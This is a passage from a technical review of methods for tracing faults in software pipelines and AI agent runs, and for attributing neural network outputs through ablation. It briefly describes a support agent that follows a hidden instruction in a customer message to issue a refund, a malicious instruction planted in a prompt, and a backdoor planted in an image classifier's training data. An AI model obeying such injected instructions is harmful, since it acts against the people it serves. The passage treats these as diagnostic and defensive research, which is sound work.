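| Data stream | Score | Share of all scores, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 0.0163 | 50.3% |
| Complex claims | −0.0081 | 24.9% |
| Payout for simple claims | 0.0031 | 9.5% |
| Input | 0.0014 | 4.3% |
| Calculated claim value | 0.0011 | 3.4% |
| Low-value claims | 0.0011 | 3.4% |
| Output | −0.0006 | 2.0% |
| Payout for complex claims | −0.0004 | 1.3% |
| High-value claims | 0.0003 | 0.9% |

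The highest score points to the bug because it belongs to the simple claims, which come straight from the sorting component. The complex stream lost the claims that the simple stream gained, and it has the lowest score but the second-largest share. A developer who also suspected the complex stream would trace the problem to the same component.

Paleyes and Lawrence call the shares probabilities and suggest that developers use them to judge how confident the procedure is. A share of 50.3% is the portion of the blame that the algorithm assigned to a stream in this run. I'd be careful about treating it as a measure of confidence, because the paper doesn't check whether streams with a share of about one half are at fault half the time.

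The other four experiments used different faults and two more dataflow frameworks. In one, the researchers raised the claimed amounts by 50% and left the insurance program alone, so the input was the correct explanation. In another, they slowed a component of an earthquake-monitoring dashboard by half a second to a second and used the algorithm to explain why fewer messages were getting through. In each of the last two, they altered one of the two inputs to a program that measures the chemical make-up of two DNA segments.

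They ran each of the five experiments 20 times on randomised data. In every experiment, the component or input they had tampered with got the highest average score, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). This is a good result for a method that has to tell a broken component from an unusual input. But an average over 20 runs doesn't show how often a single run would mislead a developer, and the paper doesn't compare the algorithm with anything simpler. The faults were also blatant and occurred one at a time, and the researchers knew when each had begun.

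They don't consider the technique ready for production. None of their graphs had more than 20 nodes, whereas modern software can have hundreds or thousands. The algorithm can't handle loops, which are normal in complex software. They also want to study pipelines in which each item passing through is a whole data set, as often happens in machine learning.

A causal graph can also help before anything has gone wrong. *Can causality accelerate experimentation in software systems?* (Paleyes, Li and Lawrence, 2024) treats a change to a component's code as an intervention in the graph and estimates its effects downstream. The aim is to run experiments with fewer resources and catch harmful updates before release. As with the demand team's new forecasting model, these estimates are unreliable if the change produces values that later components have never received.

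### Why fitted models fail on rare events

The tracing algorithm compares two periods, so it can't explain a single strange output. For that, an analyst can fit a causal model to past records and use it to estimate whether the output would have been normal if a given component had behaved as usual. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains why these counterfactual estimates are often wrong in exactly the cases people ask about.

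Suppose a web service's delay in milliseconds is the square of the number of requests waiting, plus a little noise. Usually one to three requests are waiting. An analyst who doesn't know this rule fits the line $4x - 3$ to past records, where $x$ is the number of requests waiting. For one to three requests, the line is never more than a millisecond from the true curve. Then a fault elsewhere leaves ten requests waiting, and the delay reaches 100 milliseconds. The analyst wants to know what the delay would have been with only two requests waiting.

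The first step, called abduction, is to estimate the noise on that occasion. The model's line predicts 37 milliseconds for ten requests, so the other 63 count as noise. For two requests the line predicts 5 milliseconds, and adding the same noise gives 68, but the true answer is 4. The analyst would wrongly conclude that a shorter queue would have left most of the delay in place, and would look for the cause elsewhere.

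If $f$ is the true rule, $\hat f$ the fitted one, $x$ the anomalous value and $x'$ the usual one, the error of the counterfactual is

$$\big[\hat f(x') - f(x')\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Here the sum is 1 + 63. The first bracket is small because the model has many records near $x'$. The second is the model's error at the anomaly, where it has no records.

The proposed remedy is to draw the noise at random from the model's errors on ordinary records instead of estimating it for that occasion. The model then predicts 5 milliseconds for two requests, give or take the usual noise. Nagalapatti and colleagues call this an interventional estimate. It describes a typical occasion with two requests waiting rather than the one that went wrong, so it can be off by about as much as the noise varies. They prove an error bound of this kind for a chain of components, whereas their bound for the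 counterfactual estimate grows with the difference between ordinary and anomalous data.

The full method, In-Distribution Interventions (IDI), first lists the components that behaved abnormally while all their inputs were normal. It then resets each of them to a usual value in the fitted model and keeps those whose reset returns the final output to normal. If several faults may be present, it also resets candidates together and divides the credit among them by Shapley value. The method assumes at most one root cause on any path to the output.

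The researchers tested IDI on artificial systems with planted faults and on PetShop, a benchmark of slowdowns in a cloud system made of many small services. The table gives the share of root causes that each version ranked at the top.

| Test | Counterfactuals for every component | Filter, then counterfactuals | Filter, then interventions (IDI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, one fault | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
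| Linear system, several faults | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curved system, one fault | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curved system, several faults | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Curved system with unrecoverable noise, one fault | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Curved system with unrecoverable noise, several faults | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| PetShop, low latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, high latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
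| PetShop, temporal latency | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The paper's main comparison gives IDI 0.60 where this table has 0.70, a difference of one case in ten.)

Most of the improvement came from the filter, although the paper presents the interventions as its main idea. On curved systems with one fault, the filter alone raised the score from 0.30 to 1.00. Drawing the noise at random made a large difference only when there were several faults and the noise could not be recovered. It made a moderate difference on two kinds of PetShop problem. An older method, which uses no counterfactuals and only searches for an abnormal component with normal inputs, scored 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 on PetShop.

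Counterfactuals remain the better choice where the fitted model is also accurate on unusual inputs. With enough data and the right form of model, their error shrinks towards zero, while IDI's error stops shrinking once it reaches the size of the noise.

### Asking a language model to read the log

A pipeline built from AI agents is harder to diagnose than an insurance program. Each agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A wrong decision at step 3 may have no visible effect until step 50. Most researchers define the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. They look for it by having a language model judge the log, by predicting how a corrected run would have gone, or by correcting a suspected step and rerunning the agent.

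The judge requires the least computation of these methods. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best of the three judging methods tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 didn't solve the problem.

Newer models do better, especially on the benchmark's successor. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs with planted errors. Its builders replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected an error at one step, and let the agent continue. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on both benchmarks, along with its own method, a small network trained to spot the responsible step from the internal states of a language model processing the log. These are the percentages of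 runs in which each method named the right step.

| Method | Who&When, automatically built systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

The last column may overstate how rapid progress has been, because planted errors can be recognizable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. It can't compare a step with the rest of the run, so it can't detect, for example, that the agent claims to hold a book it never found. It still picked out the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which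 read the whole runs, found 58.8% of the errors in the first system.

The runs of that system, a text-game agent, contain a second clue to the error's location. After the builders inject an error, the agent's remaining steps contain no written reasoning, so the error is the last step with any reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small language models on the benchmark's labels to act as judges, and these judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the same judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9 points.

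Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so nobody knows how much of its 91.4% score depends on such cues. Reliance on them could explain its much lower scores on Who&When, but so could its training data, which included other runs from Who&When Pro but none from Who&When.

AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, allows a more direct comparison. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two tied overall, so changing the number of planted errors would have put one ahead. Making a benchmark larger doesn't help much with this problem. *CatchBench* (2026), another benchmark, leaves out Who&When Pro partly because several errors injected into the same original run aren't independent tests.

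Another difficulty is that many natural failures have no responsible step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of customer-service agents. They used replay to look for a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a human. By convention, the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end.

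A rule that always names the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data studied. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. A judge's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the rule's accuracy on the same runs.

### Predicting how a corrected run would have gone

An analyst can ask a language model what would have happened if a step had gone differently, instead of asking it who is to blame. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite the whole log as it should have gone, given the correct final answer. To test step 5, for example, it joins the corrected steps 1 to 5 to the original steps from 6 onwards and simulates the outcome. If the result moves closer to the correct answer, step 5 probably mattered. Combined with a map of which steps depend on which, this method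 improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

The original step 6 was a response to the original step 5. An agent that had looked up the right customer would not have refunded the wrong one. The simulation must therefore either evaluate a log that no agent would have produced or predict how the agent would have behaved instead.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use both execution and prediction to find which steps were responsible for a failure. Their program prompts a language model for three corrected versions of each step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. On programming tasks, it checks this by running the code. On web search tasks, it can't repeat the rest of the run reliably, so a language model predicts the outcome. The paper is inconsistent about school arithmetic problems, which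 the description of the experiments lists under prediction and an appendix lists under execution.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Only 201 of those repairs were on programming tasks, so between 181 and 354 were only predicted to work, depending on which account of the arithmetic problems is right. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of two web-search benchmarks and found that 90.9% and 86.2% of the predicted successes were real. That accuracy is respectable, but the sample is small, and CausalFlow had access to the correct answer when it wrote the repairs. Withholding the answer lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points on one of these benchmarks and 6 on the other, and an engineer facing a new failure often won't have the answer.

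### Running the agent again

Execution removes the need to guess, but the results can vary because language models don't make the same choice every time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this variation to measure whether a decision mattered. The program keeps the recorded steps before step $k$, has the agent decide step $k$ again and continue to the end, and repeats this many times. If the run now fails less often, the decision at step $k$ made a difference.

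Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund, and sends the customer a friendly confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but it decided to do so earlier.

Suppose the agent makes the bad refund decision 30% of the time, and everything after that decision is automatic. Rerunning the decision cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Rerunning the harmless look-up before it has the same effect, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Rerunning the refund step itself changes nothing. The size of the effect therefore can't distinguish the look-up from the decision. Shah's rule is to choose what he calls the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which in this example is the decision.

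The step the rule selects depends on how many times the program repeats each step. With few repeats, a small effect late in the run may be indistinguishable from zero, and the rule will then select an earlier step.

It also can't cope with failures that need two mistakes. In Shah's test of this case, an artificial run goes wrong only if two particular steps both do. The true total effect of the steps is 0.91, which corresponds to each of them going wrong 30% of the time when resampled, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure when the program holds the steps in $S$ at their recorded, bad values and resamples the rest. Then $v$ is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one, and 1 with both. The Shapley value of each step is

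$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455.$$

Shah's program estimates these values from random samples. It got 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third that didn't matter. The single-step method would assign about 0.91 to the earlier step and 0.70 to the later one, which together are far more than the total.

This shows that the arithmetic works when the answer is known. It is weaker evidence about real agents, since Shah validated the method only on small artificial models. His demonstrations use simulated tools because rerunning a real support agent could issue the same refund dozens of times.

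Agents also sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help, and a careless experiment will credit the diagnosis for that. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens. They built a simulation of a retailer's back office and collected 62 failures that the same agent kept repeating on the same task. When they restarted these runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Their score for a diagnosis therefore subtracts a placebo:

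$$\text{repair}(t, a') = \text{success rate after } a' \text{ at step } t \;-\; \text{success rate after repeating } a_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's original action and $a'$ is the replacement that the diagnosing model proposes. The agent continues five times from each.

Thirteen models each read the failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and proposed one replacement action per run. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the worst by 32.3, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the models reliably. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once with the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, whereas repeating the original refund would have led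 to three successes.

Canale and Soulis also scored the models the usual way, by agreement with a label, which here was the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repairs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.43. This casts doubt on benchmarks that score judges only by agreement with labels, whoever wrote the labels.

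The researchers acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't prove what originally caused the failure. An action can rescue a run by working around an earlier mistake. A model that is good at explaining failures may also be poor at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it saw the whole run and knew the run had failed, but 30.6 when it had to watch the same runs as they unfolded and choose one moment to step in.

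### When a restored run is not the same run

All these experiments assume that the program can restore the agent's environment exactly to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption on a benchmark whose simulated tools fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and compared what happened next with the original run. They used a fixed policy instead of a language model, so that the agent would always respond to the same situation in the same way and add no randomness of its own.

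The snapshots matched the original states on the usual check, a hash of their contents, but the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. The live run had already used part of the sequence produced by the generator's seed, while the restored runs started the same sequence again from the beginning. A tool call that had failed in the live run could therefore succeed in the restored one. When the researchers also saved and restored the generator's position, the divergence disappeared in all 24 states.

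Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the start, revealed the fault. Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed it, because five copies restored from the same snapshot with the same seed all started from the same wrong position and agreed in every state. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the fixed policy retried failed calls and the grades never differed.

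Whether a replay must reproduce the original run's tool failures depends on the question. To estimate how often the agent would have succeeded if it had sent a different email, tool failures can be drawn at random in each replay, provided there are enough replays and the failures have the right probabilities. The divergence rates were close to what independent random draws would produce. To determine whether a particular run would have succeeded, the replay has to reproduce the same tool failures, because otherwise the analyst may credit the new email with a success that was due to a tool call happening to work.

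Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure and publish the rate of agreement between restored and live runs. They found no such rate for the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow. Canale and Soulis do part of this. Their simulated shop contains no randomness, and before changing anything, their program checks that the replay reproduces every recorded observation byte for byte. Exact replay may be impossible with a language model running on a company's servers, because its output can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

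### Training an emulator on replays

Executed counterfactuals are the best evidence available about agents, but they take a lot of computation. Testing one replacement at each step of a 66-step run, with five continuations from the replacement and five from a placebo, would take 660 continuations. An emulator trained on such replays could predict how a given change at a given step would affect the outcome, so that only the uncertain cases would need to be run.

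*AgenTracer* (2026) used counterfactual replay and injected faults to label failed runs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the step responsible for a failure. According to figures quoted by Jin and colleagues, the model finds the correct step in 37.3% of Who&When runs from automatically built systems and 20.7% of those from hand-built ones. This is slightly better than GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time.

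Planted faults are useful training data because they supply cases missing from past records. A few deliberate runs with ten requests waiting would have shown the analyst of the web service that the line was wrong. But an emulator trained only on planted faults may learn to recognize signs of planting, as the fine-tuned judges did. Its training data should include natural failures, and its developers should report its accuracy on those separately. They should also compare it with the rule that names the last step. This comparison is particularly relevant to methods such as *Error Trace Regression*, which fits a statistical model to healthy runs and then uses how unusual each step is, and where it falls in the run, to estimate whether the run is heading for failure.

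The effect measured in each replay is also noisy. If an agent's true success rate after some change is 50%, the rate observed over five continuations has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The difference between two such rates, one for the change and one for the placebo, has a standard error of about 32 points. An emulator can average out this noise over many similar cases, but it will be overconfident if it treats each observed difference as exact.

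Restoration errors don't average out in the same way. If every replay starts the random number generator from the wrong position, or leaves out some other part of the system's state, the emulator will learn to predict the restored system. It could then predict new replays almost perfectly and still be wrong about the live agent, so developers need to test it on live runs as well as on replays held back from training.

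## Experiments that predict the effect of removing parts of a model or its input

A single neural network is much easier to rerun than an AI agent. Anyone with a copy of the network can disable part of it, run it again on the same input, and record how the output changes, without having to undo side effects such as sent emails or issued refunds. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of thousands of executed counterfactuals and fit an emulator to them.

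The recipe is much the same each time. Researchers divide the network, or the text it reads, into parts. They ablate a random subset of the parts, meaning that they disable or overwrite them, and record the output. After many such runs, they fit an emulator that predicts the output from the list of parts left intact, and test it on random subsets that they did not use for fitting. (LIME does something similar with the inputs to a single decision.)

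### A network with three parts

Suppose the supply model contains a small network that classifies suppliers' emails as "late" or "on time". Its output is a margin, the score for "late" minus the score for "on time", so a positive margin means "late". Parts A and B both respond to the word "closure", and either one alone is enough. Part C responds to a date. Three parts have only eight subsets, so an analyst can run the network with each one.

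| Parts left intact | Real margin | Linear surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 6 |
| A, B | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 5 | 4 |
| B, C | 5 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| None | −1 | 0 |

The linear surrogate gives each part a fixed weight and predicts the margin by adding the weights of the intact parts to a constant. Because every subset appears once, the best-fitting weight for a part is the average margin with it minus the average margin without it. For A, that is 4 − 2 = 2. B and C also get weights of 2, and the constant is zero.

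Every prediction is off by 1, although the correlation between the predictions and the real margins is high, at 0.87. The surrogate predicts that ablating A alone will lower the margin by 2, but the margin doesn't change, because B still responds to "closure".

Ablating one part at a time has the opposite fault. It gives A and B each a score of zero, even though ablating both lowers the margin from 5 to 1. The analyst might therefore conclude that the network ignores the word "closure", and would not expect this drop.

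### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied this recipe to the inside of large networks. Their method is called COAR, short for "component attribution via regression". For an input $z$, they run the network $m$ times, ablate a different random subset $C_i$ of its components each time, and choose the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

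$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(b + v_i^\top w - f(z, C_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is a list with a 1 for each intact component and a 0 for each ablated one. The output $f(z,C_i)$ is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label. Setting a component's weights to zero ablates it.

COAR was tested on three image classifiers, each trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. In two of the classifiers, the components are filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole image. In the third, they are rows of the network's weight matrices.

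| Network | Pictures | Components | Ablated in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

On new random ablations of ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results. The best of the four other methods, which ablates one component at a time, had a correlation of 0.34. On ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the test ablated 10% of the components, the same share used to fit COAR, and 0.68 when it ablated 15%. COAR was more accurate than the other methods on all three image networks tested. It also predicted the effects of ablations in language models, with a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no reading questions.

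A correlation of 0.65 means that the weights account for only about 42% of the variation in the margin when some 1,100 filters are disabled at once. The best rival accounts for about 12%.

On ResNet-50, COAR still predicted the effects of removal better than ablating one component at a time when it used only a fifth of its usual runs. That is about 20,000 runs, compared with 22,720 for ablating each component once. COAR's advantage is therefore more likely to come from training on runs that resemble the test runs, with many components missing together, than from using more runs.

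The method requires a lot of computation because each explained input needs its own set of runs. Explaining GPT-2's output on 1,000 stories, with 200,000 ablations each, takes 200 million runs. On ResNet-18, using a fifth of the runs lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65.

Shah and colleagues also used the weights to edit networks. They planted a fault in a ResNet-18 by adding a small blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in its training data. The network came to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane, and adding the square to test pictures cut its accuracy from 89% to 37%. To find the filters responsible, they computed COAR weights for ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, and gave each filter $i$ the score

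$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}.$$

$T$ is the set of pictures with the square, and $R$ is the set without it. $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's weight in each set. A very negative score means the filter pushes the network away from the right label mainly when the square is present. Ablating the 25 filters with the lowest scores, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on pictures without it by no more than 1%.

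This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers knew the cause of the errors and the repair worked on pictures that had not been used to choose the filters. Repairs of natural errors are harder to interpret. Ablating three filters made ResNet-50 recognise a ballpoint pen that it had labelled a keyboard. The researchers could correct every misclassified picture in ImageNet's validation set in this way, one at a time, and the median drop in overall accuracy was at most 0.2%. But with 22,720 filters to choose from, there may nearly always be a few whose removal corrects the label, whether or not they caused the mistake.

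### Removing sentences from a prompt

Users of language models more often want to know which part of the input led to the model's answer. Suppose the supply model is a language model that reads 98 sentences of correspondence and writes, "Delivery will take eight weeks." *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) would delete about half of the sentences at random, compute the probability $p$ that the model would still write that statement, and repeat.

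ContextCite predicts $y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of $p$, since a weighted sum can take any value but a probability must stay between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights by a method called LASSO, which minimises

$$\sum_i \big(b + v_i^\top w - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 weights and a constant, but they used 32 runs for an example with 98 sentences.

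Users typically ask about deleting one or two sentences from an otherwise complete text, which is very different from deleting half of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

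These scores show what led the model to write a statement, which may not be what supports it. If the model predicted an eight-week delay because it misread an email about a different factory, that email should score highly even though it gives no reason to expect the delay. The high score would help a user looking for the misreading but mislead one who took the scores for ordinary citations.

ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every statement. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fitted one that works for every statement a given model writes. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier word contributes when the model computes the next one. The model calculates these separately in many units called attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. AT2 scores a passage $s$ by

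$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s),$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the passage while the model writes the statement. The coefficients $\theta_h$ are the same for all statements. The researchers chose them so that the scores predicted the results of 64,000 ablations, 32 for each of 2,000 examples.

Once AT2's coefficients are fitted, scoring a new statement takes less than half the time of a single run of the model. AT2 was about as accurate as surrogates fitted afresh to each statement with many ablations. Averaging the heads instead of weighting them by the coefficients was much worse on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. Fitting the coefficients takes as many runs as explaining 2,000 statements with 32 ablations each, so AT2 saves computation for anyone with more statements than that. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves computation by measuring the effects of deletions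 on a smaller language model, but the smaller that model is, the less faithful its scores are to the original model.

In a long conversation, the passage that led to a statement may itself be the model's summary of an earlier email. *Tokengeist* (2026) therefore applies ContextCite again to the passages it finds, and repeats this back through the conversation. On conversations between agents and users, this did better than a single application on every measure and for all four models tested.

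### Combinations that a sum of weights misses

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are complimentary only together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that methods that score words separately give each of these two words a positive score. Their method adds terms for combinations.

The three-part network shows how. Let $x$ be −1 for an intact part and +1 for an ablated one. The real margin is then exactly

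$$f = 3 - x_A - x_B - x_C - x_A x_B.$$

The linear surrogate consists of the first four terms. The missing product $x_A x_B$ is always 1 or −1, which is why every prediction was off by 1. Each of the four terms after the constant contributes a quarter of the variance, so the linear surrogate has a fidelity of 0.75, measured as the share of variance it accounts for. More parts allow more products, and the general form is

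$$f = \sum_{T} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i,$$

with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every possible set $T$ of parts.

A text of 100 words has over 75 million sets of five words, too many to estimate a coefficient for each. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets. It finds those sets from changes in the signs of their terms. If the analyst reverses the state of A in every run, ablating it where it was intact and restoring it where it was ablated, every term that contains $x_A$ changes sign. The product $x_A x_B$ changes sign if the analyst reverses only A or only B, but reversing C has no effect on it. SPEX arranges the runs so that large terms mostly appear one at a time, which lets the pattern of sign changes identify the members of a set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, supplies a short list of reversals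 that can identify sets of up to about five parts.

SPEX works on texts of up to about 1,000 words, and its fidelity was up to 20% higher than that of methods that score words separately. However, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that it needs about 20,000 model runs for a single input with 100 parts.

ProxySPEX reduced the number of model runs needed roughly tenfold by using a pattern in language models' responses. When a set of words had a large joint effect, most of the sets formed by dropping one of its words had large effects too. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns. In the three-part network, a tree could capture the redundancy completely by checking whether A is intact and, if not, whether B is. ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to the results of random ablations, converts the trees exactly into a sum of products, and keeps the largest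 terms. About 200 terms are enough. It was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. In a simulation where sets of five parts mattered but their subsets didn't, the trees did badly.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They disabled 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions each time, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. They then used the emulator to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. It was more accurate than both the models reduced with LASSO and the best of 5,000 random choices. This test is demanding because a search for the best subset tends to pick one that the emulator overrates.

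### Ablation is not removal

Shah and colleagues say that ablating a component does not really remove it. Setting a filter's weights to zero gives the rest of the network values unlike those it normally receives, and COAR predicts the result of that disturbance.

The same thing would happen in the buying system. Suppose an analyst "removed" the delivery forecast on the Monday of the 8,200-fan order by setting it to zero. The stock rule would treat delivery as immediate and order 1,000 × 1 − 800 = 200 fans, so the forecast would seem to account for 8,000. If the analyst instead set the forecast to the usual two weeks, it would account for 6,000, as before. The stock rule can't run without a delivery forecast, so neither number is the effect of having none.

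To check how much the choice of ablation method matters, Shah and colleagues halved the filters' outputs in ResNet-18 instead of setting their weights to zero. The surrogate's weights were similar under both methods, and those fitted to halving also predicted the effects of zeroing. This is reassuring, but both methods shrink the filters' outputs, so replacing each output with a typical value from other pictures would have been a harder test. The number of components ablated also matters. Zeroing 15% of them badly damaged the two ResNets but not the ViT, so the researchers used smaller fractions.

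Methods for text also differ in how they remove parts of the input. ContextCite deletes sentences, AT2 blocks attention to them, and SPEX replaces words with placeholders. Deleting "never" from the review leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, while replacing it with a placeholder makes the sentence incomplete. Deleting a sentence from an email can also change what a later "it" refers to. Two methods may therefore give a passage different scores even if both perfectly predict the effects of their own ablations.

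### Parts that stand in for one another

Redundancy is common in real models. When Kang and colleagues explained why a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, they found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, meaning that the parts' joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

A passage can also be redundant with what a language model learned in training. It can then get a score near zero even though it supports the answer, because the model would have given the same answer without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods before and after training models further on some of the relevant facts. The methods ranked the passages quite differently afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and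 0.43, where 1 is perfect.

A score near zero correctly predicts that deleting the passage would change little, so Trinh and colleagues seem too harsh in calling such scores unfaithful. But a user may read the score as "irrelevant" and discard the evidence needed to check the answer. The usual tests can't detect this problem because they also work by deleting passages.

The newest method has the same blind spot. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each word of a prompt on its own. They complain that surrogates such as ContextCite's come with no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. Their method instead treats deletion as gradual, from 0 (intact) to 1 (deleted), and expands the model's output as a Taylor series around the complete prompt. It needs the series to be stable, which means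 that the size of the terms of degree $r$ satisfies

$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every $B > 0$, where $\alpha(B)$ does not grow with the length of the prompt. If so, the number of evaluations needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Halving the error roughly doubles the work. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

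The method needs derivatives from inside the model, so it won't work through an ordinary chat service. Experiments on the small model Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with stability, but the researchers note that not every way of partly deleting a word will satisfy it.

A method like this would correctly predict that ablating A alone changes nothing in the three-part network, where the linear surrogate predicted a drop of 2. It would also correctly predict no change from ablating B alone. The analyst would still not know that the network depends on the word "closure".

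### What the parts compute

Even a perfect emulator of ablations would not show what the parts do. The table for the three-part network would be the same if A and B responded to the supplier's name instead of the word "closure". To find out what a filter responded to, Shah and colleagues collected the pictures for which it had its highest weights. Some filters' pictures shared a clear subject, such as purple flowers or watch faces, but other filters' pictures had nothing obvious in common. Butler and colleagues describe finding the combinations that matter as a step before working out how a model computes with them, which is the aim of replacement models.

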